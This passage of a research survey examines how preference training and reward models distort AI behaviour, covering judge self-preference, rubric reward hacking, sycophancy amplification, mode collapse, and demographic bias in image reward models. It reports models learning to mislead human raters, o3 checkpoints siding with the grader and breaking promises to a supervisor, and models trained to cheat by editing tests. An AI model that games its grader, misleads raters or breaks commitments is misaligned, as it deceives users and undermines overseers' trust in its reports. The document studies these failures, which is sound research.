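
GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so its ratio, though it sounds alarming, probably compares two small error rates. The judge may also be repeating a mistake rather than favouring its own work, since a model that misinterprets a problem when writing code may misinterpret it the same way when checking the code. Raters similarly approve a user's mistake when they believe it themselves. In either case, training a policy with a closely related judge would reward errors that both make.

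Other comparisons show that self-preference varies widely between judges. On one benchmark, *UDA* (2025) reports that judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above those given by other judges. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in older Claude models, and a bias against its own answers in Llama 3 8B. Claude and GPT judges also favoured models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

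Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was much weaker with rubrics than with pairwise comparisons. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced it further but did not eliminate it. On HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective, self-preference skewed scores by up to 10 points relative to such a vote.

### How rubrics fail

A rubric can omit a criterion, or include one that an output can satisfy in form only. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these two failures. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (gpt-oss-120b). Three leading models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the results.

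To measure how often answers met criteria in form only, they looked at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share of these judgments that all three checking models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training with the weak judge. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The training judges had accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, credited answers with claims they never made, or accepted answers that were only on the right general topic.

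Criteria missing from the rubric were a problem even with the stronger judge. The three checking models preferred the trained policy's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

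The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% went to correctness or to things an answer should avoid. Over training, satisfaction rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind of criterion and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), criteria asking for safety advice carried 8.4% of the weight. A stock line about consulting a doctor can satisfy such criteria.

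This evidence is limited because the judgements made without a rubric also came from AI models, and each set-up had only one training run. A simple preference for length can't explain the result, though, since the trained policy wrote the longer answers and lost. Liu and colleagues also found that rubrics did not prevent over-optimisation. Adding them raised a non-reasoning judge's agreement with the standard from 0.88 to 0.90, but the policies trained with it still received high scores from their own judge and low scores from gpt-oss-120b.

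Weights are a third weak point. Gunjal and colleagues assigned theirs by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall such as misinformation. In a rubric with one criterion of each kind, an answer that meets only the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall scores 1.9/2.9 = 0.66. An answer that contains misinformation but meets the other three criteria scores higher, at 2.0/2.9 = 0.69. If the pitfall had a weight of 1.1, the first answer would score higher, by 0.68 to 0.65. No experiment supports 0.9 over 1.1, and the researchers call fixed weights brittle. They got better results by letting the judge combine the criteria, but the weights are then unknown.

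Some researchers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues hide a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step so that the policy can't rely on a fixed list. Hiding criteria can't make up for ones the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair a rubric's defects before training begins.

### Whether written criteria remove bias

Written criteria are meant to replace tastes that raters may not know they have with standards that anyone can inspect. If a rubric doesn't mention length or flattery, an output should gain nothing from either. Some evidence supports this. Gunjal and colleagues found that a rubric made judges of every size better at choosing the answer that practitioners had approved, and that small judges improved the most. Criteria are also quick to change. When Bai and colleagues' models became too accusatory, rewording the principles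 seemed to help.

An AI judge given a written rubric still has to interpret the criteria, and it brings its own biases to each decision. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) models human error as random noise that averages out, and an AI judge's error as a fixed bias that more data won't remove. This understates the bias of human raters, whose shared taste for confident or agreeable answers doesn't average out either.

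AI judges do apply their preferences more consistently than human raters, however, and this can measurably amplify a bias. Suppose human raters choose bulleted lists 60% of the time, and an AI judge with the same taste chooses them 95% of the time. The reward gap in favor of lists rises from 0.405 to ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. At β = 1, a policy that initially uses lists half the time would end up using them 95% of the time instead of 60%. The Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish a strong preference from a slight one that the judge applies every time.

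A rubric with no criteria about lists might reduce that 95%, but only if the judge follows it closely. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference persisted even when the criteria were completely objective. On HealthBench, it was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy, so the choice of criteria seems to influence how much the judge's bias affects the scores.

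## Training against the score: how a small preference becomes a strong habit

Even if raters choose bulleted lists only 60% of the time, strong enough optimisation can produce a policy that almost always writes them. How far a habit spreads depends on the reward gap, which reflects what raters like, and on two factors that don't reflect it, the strength of optimisation and how often the starting policy already behaved that way.

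### The condition for amplification

Shapira and colleagues proved an exact condition for training to make a behaviour more common. Let g be 1 for an output that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't, so the average of g is the behaviour's frequency. Since the best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's outputs, the frequency changes by

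$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]}{Z}-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g,\,e^{r/\beta})}{Z}$$

Because Z is positive, training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour correlates positively with the exponentiated reward across the starting policy's outputs.

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that training can amplify a quirk that tends to accompany good answers, whatever the cause of the correlation, even if the evaluator is indifferent to the quirk.

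The condition becomes simpler when outputs fall into two groups, such as answers that agree with a user's mistake and answers that correct it. Let p be the share of agreeing answers at the start, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing and correcting answers. After training, the share of agreeing answers is

$$p^* = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Training thus multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, and agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

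### From a 60% preference to a 96% habit

Suppose a starting policy agrees with a user's error 30% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 60% of the time. The fitted reward gap is then 0.405. If all agreeing answers have the same score, and all corrections do too, m₁/m₀ is exp(0.405/β), or 1.5^(1/β). The table also shows a policy that starts by agreeing only 1% of the time.

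| β | Odds multiplied by | Agreement, starting at 30% | Agreement, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 49% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 76% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 96% | 37% |

At β = 0.1, the policy agrees with the error 96% of the time, although raters preferred the correction in 40% of comparisons. The reward model matches the raters' preferences exactly in this example, so all of the exaggeration comes from optimisation.

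Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Readers can infer little about the strength of training from a published β unless they also know the scale of the rewards.

Shapira and colleagues note that a policy confident in its own knowledge has little room to change, because the shift is proportional to p(1 − p). The last column supports this for moderate optimisation, but at β = 0.1 a policy that almost never agreed with the error comes to agree with it more than a third of the time.

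### A few very high scores can reverse the direction

Real scores vary within each group. When optimisation is weak, the group with the higher average score becomes more common. As β falls, exp(r/β) gives more and more weight to the highest scores, and a few outputs can determine which group becomes more common.

Suppose every correction scores 1. Among the answers that agree with the user, 95% score 0 and the other 5% are persuasive enough to score 3, for an average of 0.15. A policy that agreed 30% of the time before training would agree 24% of the time after training at β = 1, but 55% of the time at β = 0.5, where training favors high scores more strongly. A developer who tried β = 1 first would conclude that the reward model discourages flattery, then find the opposite at β = 0.5.

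The average reward gap is thus a good guide to the effects of light training but not heavy training. To predict the effects of heavy training, auditors also need to look at the highest scores in each group. This takes many samples per prompt because the highest-scoring outputs may be rare.

### Selecting the best of several answers

For best-of-N sampling, Shapira and colleagues give a matching result. With U again standing for the share of the starting policy's outputs that score no higher than a given one, the frequency of a behaviour changes by

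$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g,\,U^{N-1})$$

If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the procedure returns a correction only when all N draws are corrections. If the policy agrees in 30% of draws, the procedure returns an agreeing answer with probability 1 − 0.7^N, which is 76% for N = 4 and 99.7% for N = 16. Training at β = 0.2 in the earlier example also gave 76%.

Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distance between them. If each agreeing answer scored just 0.01 more than each correction, best-of-4 would still raise agreement to 76%, while training at β = 0.2 would raise it only to 31%. When the two groups' scores overlap, best-of-N raises agreement less, because some corrections outscore agreeing answers.

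### How often reward models favour the user's error

Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are using factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer by asking whether it is sure. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. They scored all 128 using open reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons.

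Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for reward models of different sizes and architectures.

The researchers then divided the prompts by which group of answers had scored higher, and applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. Some of this was bound to happen, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. But the experiment also showed that a gap measured on answers one model had been instructed to write carried over to another model's ordinary answers.

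The instructions are also a weakness, because a model told to support the user may write in a warmer or more assertive style, and reward models may score that style higher regardless of the answer's content. The researchers acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also have no error to correct, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The figure of 30% to 40% is therefore a rough estimate for older, fairly small reward models.

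It also means that corrections scored higher on most prompts, and on those prompts optimisation should make a model more truthful. Yet a published model trained with PPO agreed with users' errors more often overall than the model it started from. Shapira and colleagues did not train that model, so the comparison is consistent with their account but does not establish what caused the increase.

The proofs are valid, but they rest on strong assumptions. The account of how raters' preferences become scores assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give any output any score. The account of training assumes that the policy reaches the exact optimum on each prompt separately. A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit that raises the score on 35% of prompts could spread to the rest. The best-of-N result doesn't require an ideal optimiser or a perfectly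 fitted reward model, because it describes the effect of selecting on any given set of scores.

### A liking for the typical reduces variety

The same mechanism can make a model repetitive. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give the example of a chatbot that was asked five times for a joke about coffee and each time answered that the coffee had filed a police report because it got mugged. Researchers call this loss of variety *mode collapse*. The usual explanations are the training algorithm or the reward model, but Zhang and colleagues trace part of it to raters, who they argue have a *typicality bias*, a preference for familiar and predictable text. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge text as truer when it is easy to process.

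A language model trained on enormous amounts of text gives typical sentences a high probability, so the researchers use its log-probability as a measure of typicality. They write the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\ln\pi_0(y|x)$$

where α is the strength of the raters' bias. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt, which has no effect on the best policy.) Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

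$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y|x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With the bias, training raises the odds between two equally good answers to the power 1 + α/β. Without it, the odds would stay the same however strong the optimisation. Suppose a starting policy tells one joke 80% of the time and an equally good one 20% of the time. If α equals β, the odds go from 4:1 to 16:1, or about 94% and 6%. If α is twice β, they go to 64:1. This happens even if raters find the jokes equally funny and only slightly prefer what sounds familiar.

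*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates correctness and helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, so the researchers could check whether the more typical one was rated more helpful. It was, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one language model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. Part of this estimate may reflect quality, though, because a typical answer may also be clearer or better organised than a less typical one that is equally correct.

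The estimates are also hard to use in the formula, because the researchers measured log-likelihood per token (a word or part of one), while the exponent applies to the probability of the whole answer. If the per-token figure is an average, an α of 0.57 is only 0.0057 per unit of total log-probability in a 100-token answer. At β = 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.06, instead of the 6.7 that comes from using 0.57 directly. In that case, typicality bias could have a large effect on very short answers, such as the name of a US state, and little effect on a long story.

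Collapse on short answers can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, on prompts where several options should come up equally often, more than 94% of calls produced the same option. For some prompts, the odds of the most common option over the others were more than a million to one. But the paper attributes this to all the instruction-focused training done after pretraining, which includes imitating written examples as well as learning from preferences.

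*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model by imitation, can leave it either less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data. This makes preference training a more plausible cause of lost variety, though it doesn't establish how much of the loss comes from raters' preference for typical responses.

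Much of the variety seems to remain in the model after preference training. Zhang and colleagues got 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing, without further training, by asking for several answers with a probability for each. They argue that different prompts collapse to different typical outputs, and that the typical output for this kind of request is a varied list.

### When the score rises and quality falls

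So far, stronger optimisation has produced more of whatever the score rewards. The score also rewards many qualities that developers want, which is why preference training works. Over-optimisation begins when further training stops improving those qualities.

A lemma in the paper by Shapira and colleagues helps to explain the turning point. As the strength of optimisation, 1/β, increases, the average of any quantity g changes at the rate

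$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(g,r)$$

where π is the policy trained to that point. If g is the score itself, the right-hand side is the variance of the score, which can't be negative. The average score therefore never falls as optimisation gets stronger. If g is the target, such as correctness, it improves only while it correlates positively with the score among the outputs that the current policy produces. That correlation can disappear once the policy has used up the easy improvements.

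Suppose the starting policy writes poor answers 60% of the time, good ones 39% and misleading ones 1%. The misleading answers are no better than the poor ones, but the reward model scores them 2, compared with 1 for good answers and 0 for poor ones.

| | Average score | Good answers | Misleading answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.41 | 39% | 1% |
| β = 1 | 0.70 | 61% | 4% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.99 | 72% | 14% |
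| β = 0.25 | 1.57 | 41% | 58% |
| β = 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The reward model would look fairly accurate in an ordinary test, because it always ranks good answers above poor ones and misleading answers are rare. Training makes misleading answers common, but a developer watching only the average score would see steady improvement through the last row.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton mapped this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published in 2022. Collecting human judgments at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model as a substitute for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised policies against the smaller ones, and tracked what the large one thought of the results. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the large model's score roughly followed

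$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

for best-of-N and

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

for reinforcement learning, with a and b fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, reach a peak and decline. For best-of-N, the peak comes at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the policy is no better than when it started. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak.

These curves show how far a reward model's scores diverge from those of whoever labelled its data. They can't reveal a bias that the labeller and the reward model share, because it would raise both scores. Later work with AI judges has the same problem. Liu and colleagues trained policies against reasoning judges, and those policies kept scoring well with gpt-oss-120b while learning to deceive AI judges.

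### More convincing without being more correct

A rater who can't tell whether an answer is right has to judge by how right it looks. Among the answers this rater scores highly, the reward may then correlate more strongly with persuasiveness than with correctness. If so, training will amplify persuasiveness.

Wen and colleagues tested this on people in 2024, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. One task was answering questions about long passages and the other was solving programming problems, and the researchers knew the right answers to both. After RLHF, the models convinced participants more often but did not solve the tasks any better. Participants' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task.

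The models misled people without being asked to, because training rewarded answers that raters approved of, even when those answers were wrong. With a longer time limit, participants would presumably have caught more of the errors. But raters in commercial projects also have limited time, and the tasks developers now want models to do can take an expert hours to check.

This also means that a favourable human evaluation may not show that a model has improved. If the people who test a model have the same limits as the people who trained it, their approval will rise whether the answers have become better or just harder to fault.

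### Models that learn what the grader rewards

Training can make a policy more persuasive without the policy representing the evaluator at all, but some recent models reason explicitly about how their work will be scored. In one transcript from an intermediate version of OpenAI's o3, a user asks for an odd number, but information attached to the prompt shows that an automated grader rewards even ones. The model gives an even number.

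Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research. They define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, where a belief is information that affects how the model acts. The covariance condition suggests why it might arise. Adapting to the grader earns a high score on almost any task, so if a policy sometimes does this successfully, training will make the tendency more common.

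Reward-seeking is hard to detect while the grader and the developer want the same thing, because a model that follows either one will produce the same output. The researchers therefore gave copies of a model opposite beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents that described the grader as preferring one style of code and the developer as preferring another. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. If R is the rate at which a model uses style f, the measure is

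$$\operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{developer wants } f)$$

where logit is the log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive value means that the model follows the grader. The documents described what each party preferred and never showed a model acting on it, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

The researchers had to put the two parties in conflict, because in early trials, when they changed only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing. They checked the final method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right party in most cases, but in its results for three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

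The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader conflicted with users, the company's leadership or an invented EU law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the results changed much less. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints were simply quicker to absorb whatever the documents contained.

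A second experiment looked at honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a task it could complete only by using that tool.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.75 | 4.2 |

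The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it saw any of the documents, so documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task did not make it less honest. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty cut broken promises to 9%, even though they described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task done. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it didn't.

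Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents mentioned none of the cheating methods, so the models seem to have learned something more general than a particular way to cheat.

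A model's written reasoning reveals only some of its attention to the grader. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported signs of grader awareness in the model's internal activity in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

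The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The checkpoints were never released, and later safety training may have changed the behaviour. Coding graders are also unusually easy to predict, since they normally reward passing the tests. Nobody has yet run the same experiment on a chatbot trained against a reward model fitted to human preferences. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such a chatbot might be more sensitive to what is rewarded in conversation than in code, which would make flattery a natural thing to test.

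Reward-seeking would be difficult to train away. When a model has learned the wrong lesson, developers usually add examples on which the right and wrong lessons lead to different outputs. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on those examples too, so they create no training pressure against reward-seeking.

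## Reward models for images and video

Developers also train image and video generators on human preferences. Many of the reward models they use are based on CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images to measure how well a picture fits a text. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how four widely used reward models were developed.

| | Starting model | Who judged the pictures | What they judged |
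|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | CLIP | Mainly English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts | How good a picture looks, whatever the prompt |
| ImageReward | BLIP, a similar model | Hired annotators | Fit with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then an overall ranking |
| PickScore | CLIP | Anonymous users of a web app, Pick-a-Pic | Which picture they preferred for their own prompt |
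| HPSv2 | CLIP | Hired annotators | Image quality first, then fit with the prompt |

Some of these groups are very small. The 798,000 ratings in HPDv2, the dataset for HPSv2, came from 57 annotators, an average of 14,000 ratings each, according to *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026).

Developers use these scores to filter training images, to adjust generators so that they score higher, and to compare finished generators. Public leaderboards use votes instead. On LMArena, visitors type a prompt and choose between images from two generators, and the site converts the votes into Elo ratings. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) checked the release documents of the 18 open-weight models on LMArena's image leaderboard in August 2026. At least ten had gone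 through preference training, three had not, and the documents for the other five were inconclusive.

### What an aesthetic filter keeps

LAION, a German non-profit, used its predictor to select good-looking pictures from 5.86 billion captioned images, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on that selection. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored at least 4.5. About 625,000 of those, or one in 1,900, reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality.

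*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) compared the captions of images on either side of that threshold. Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely to pass than expected by chance, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. Images whose captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were also more likely to pass than those mentioning Jews or Muslims. Among the images that passed, "woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 captions, more than any other identity term the researchers searched for. "Gay" or "gays" appeared in 102, and "non-binary" in none.

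The audit didn't compare otherwise similar pictures of women and men, so this result doesn't prove that the predictor scores women higher, though it is sometimes cited as proof. Captions may mention women more often on professional portraits, for example, which would score well regardless of who was in them. The audit does show how the filter changes a training set, whatever the reason.

### Scores that depend on who is in the picture

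Abdel Magid and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by scoring matched images from three datasets against prompts such as "a photo of a competent person". In each set of matched images, the person's apparent race or gender changes and the rest stays roughly the same. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt described someone as dishonest, so a simple association between White people and good qualities doesn't explain the ranking. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model's probability that a picture shows what the text describes, ranked images of White people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones, which does fit such an association.

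Occupations accounted for an average of 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps. The gaps tracked US employment statistics, with men scoring higher in male-dominated jobs and women in female-dominated ones. However, men also scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, while women didn't score higher in mostly male ones.

A reward model that gives higher scores to images of typical-looking nurses has a bias similar to the typicality bias in text. Optimising strongly for those scores could make nearly every generated nurse a woman.

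Some of these matched pairs also differed in earrings, facial hair or background. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) shows that such tests can mislead when the faces are synthetic. Xu changed only the skin's lightness in each picture. On 54 AI-generated images, the LAION predictor gave higher scores to darker skin, and picking the highest-scoring of four candidates made the selected skin darker by about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. On 210 real photographs, lighter skin scored slightly higher, and the selection effect disappeared.

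On the real faces, both the LAION predictor and PickScore gave the unaltered photograph close to the highest score and marked down changes in either direction. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered the scores by a similar amount. Most of the apparent preference about skin was therefore a reaction to the editing. Xu doesn't dispute the findings on race, which involves much more than skin tone, but the matched datasets behind those findings are synthetic too and could have the same problem.

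### Steering a generator towards a higher score

A diffusion generator turns random noise into a picture, and different noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. Abdel Magid and colleagues used a method called ReNO, which leaves the generator's parameters alone and searches for better noise. With G for the generator, p for the prompt and R for the reward model, it looks for

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} R\big(G(\varepsilon, p),\, p\big)$$

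It starts from one noise sample and adjusts the sample in small steps, each in a direction that raises the score. These experiments used 100 steps. Another term keeps the noise from becoming too unusual.

In the first experiment, the prompts described people doing ordinary things such as eating a pizza or riding a bike. A classifier flagged sexualised or otherwise unsafe images generated before and after optimisation. PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, and by 25 points with the worst-affected generator. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts, and some may have wanted sexual images, but the experiment didn't identify the cause.

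In the second experiment, the researchers tested whether optimisation changes the apparent race or gender of the people pictured. For eight combinations of race and gender and 15 occupations, they searched for noise that would produce, for example, a Black female doctor from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor in a hospital. They then optimised for a higher score from each reward model in turn. After optimisation with HPS, 89% of the people who had not looked White now did, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. People who had looked White before optimisation nearly always still did afterwards. Optimisation with ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men.

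Noise chosen in this way is unusual, so a generator might drift back to its defaults after any disturbance. The researchers' reverse test makes that explanation less likely. Lowering the scores instead of raising them better preserved Black, Latino and Asian subjects, and with HPS and ImageReward it also turned more of the other subjects Black.

A second weakness, harder to dismiss, is that the researchers assigned race and gender by comparing each picture with averages of real portraits in CLIP's internal representation. HPS is a version of CLIP, so optimising its score could move a picture towards the "White" average in ways that a person would not notice. The example images show obvious changes, but the researchers did not run a large-scale check with human viewers.

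### From preference data to video

Few video generators have reward models trained on video comparisons, so developers often apply image reward models to individual frames. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tracked gender from raters' choices to the finished videos. They fine-tuned one video generator with three reward models, using prompts that specified an activity and an ethnicity but no gender.

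The table's second column shows the number of activities for which raters more often chose a picture of that gender. The third shows the difference, in standard deviations, between the average scores of men and women. The last shows the share of men, converted from the researchers' index, (men − women)/(men + women).

| | Raters' choices | Score for men minus women | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
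| Before tuning | – | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | Men, in 18 of 26 activities | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | Data not released | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | Women, in 11 of 18 activities | −0.12 | 69% |

Tuning can reduce a generator's bias as well as increase it, depending on the direction of the reward model's own bias. Two versions of the same reward model shifted bias in opposite directions.

The evidence that raters had a preference is weak. If they had none, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 8 about 8% of the time. CLIP also scored women slightly higher (−0.07) before preference training, so the raters may have contributed little to PickScore's leaning.

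A second experiment gives better evidence that the preference data matter. Cai and colleagues built 2.94 million pairs showing the same activity and ethnicity but different genders. They trained one reward model with the man always marked as the winner and another with the woman always marked as the winner. After tuning with the first model, 98% of the people in the generated videos were men. After tuning with the second, 65% were men, so it didn't fully undo the generator's original leaning towards men.

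The results on ethnicity are less clear. The researchers report that HPSv2.1 made White people less dominant when the prompt didn't mention ethnicity. Their index subtracts an even share from each group's actual share. With seven groups, an even share is 14%, so the index can't go below −0.14, yet some published values are as low as −0.43. Such low values are possible if the even share is calculated using only the groups that appeared, and just two appeared after tuning with HPSv2.1. White people's share of the videos would then have risen from about 89% to 93%, making them more dominant. The researchers' separate measure of diversity also fell.

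### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues studied a preference that raters may not notice in themselves. They had 47 participants rank sets of four faces, telling them that all were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. They asked some participants to rank by image fidelity or quality, and others by aesthetic preference. The participants then rated how attractive each face was.

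The researchers compared the two real photographs in each set, which should have been about equally realistic. Under both instructions, participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, and the tendency was stronger when they ranked by aesthetic preference. Since they rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, their rankings may have influenced the ratings.

To see how this could affect a leaderboard, the team ran 10,000 simulated Elo tournaments on the participants' choices. When the generated faces were more attractive than the real ones, they finished 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. Asking participants to judge fidelity only reduced the lead to 117 points. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller. The researchers chose these match-ups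 to expose the problem, so the results don't measure how distorted any existing leaderboard is.

They then tested whether reward models had picked up the same preference. They used an image-editing model to alter 40 facial attributes one at a time, at varying strengths, in 100 portraits, which produced 16,000 pictures. Attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score for four of the five models trained on human preferences: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). For ImageReward, the correlation was 0.30, and it disappeared when each picture had a detailed caption. Attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest correlates for CLIP or the LAION predictor.

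ImageReward gave its raters instructions about how well images matched the prompt, their fidelity and their harmlessness, while Pick-a-Pic told its users to click the image they personally preferred. This is consistent with the effect of instructions in the human experiment, but the reward models also differ in other ways.

An edit that makes a face more attractive may also change the lighting or smooth the picture. On unedited photographs, HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. Some of that correlation could still reflect better photography.

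The effect on generation was much larger. Mannering and colleagues gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO to raise the HPSv2.1 score in 20 steps. For one of them, PixArt-α, the average attractiveness predicted by a separate model rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPSv2.1 score also rose, even though the pictures no longer matched the prompt.

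In a smaller test with 300 faces, the same reward model turned 61 men into women and three women into men. ImageReward had done the opposite with pictures of people at work. The direction of gender bias in image generation evidently depends on the reward model and the subject.

### Ugly, sad and abstract pictures

Reward models can also penalise a style or mood that the user asked for. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models marked down deliberately "anti-aesthetic" images even when the images matched the prompt perfectly. The models also gave low scores to real abstract artworks. Mannering and colleagues note that the same research found lower rewards for negative facial expressions. A user who wants a grieving face or an ugly poster may therefore get something more pleasant.

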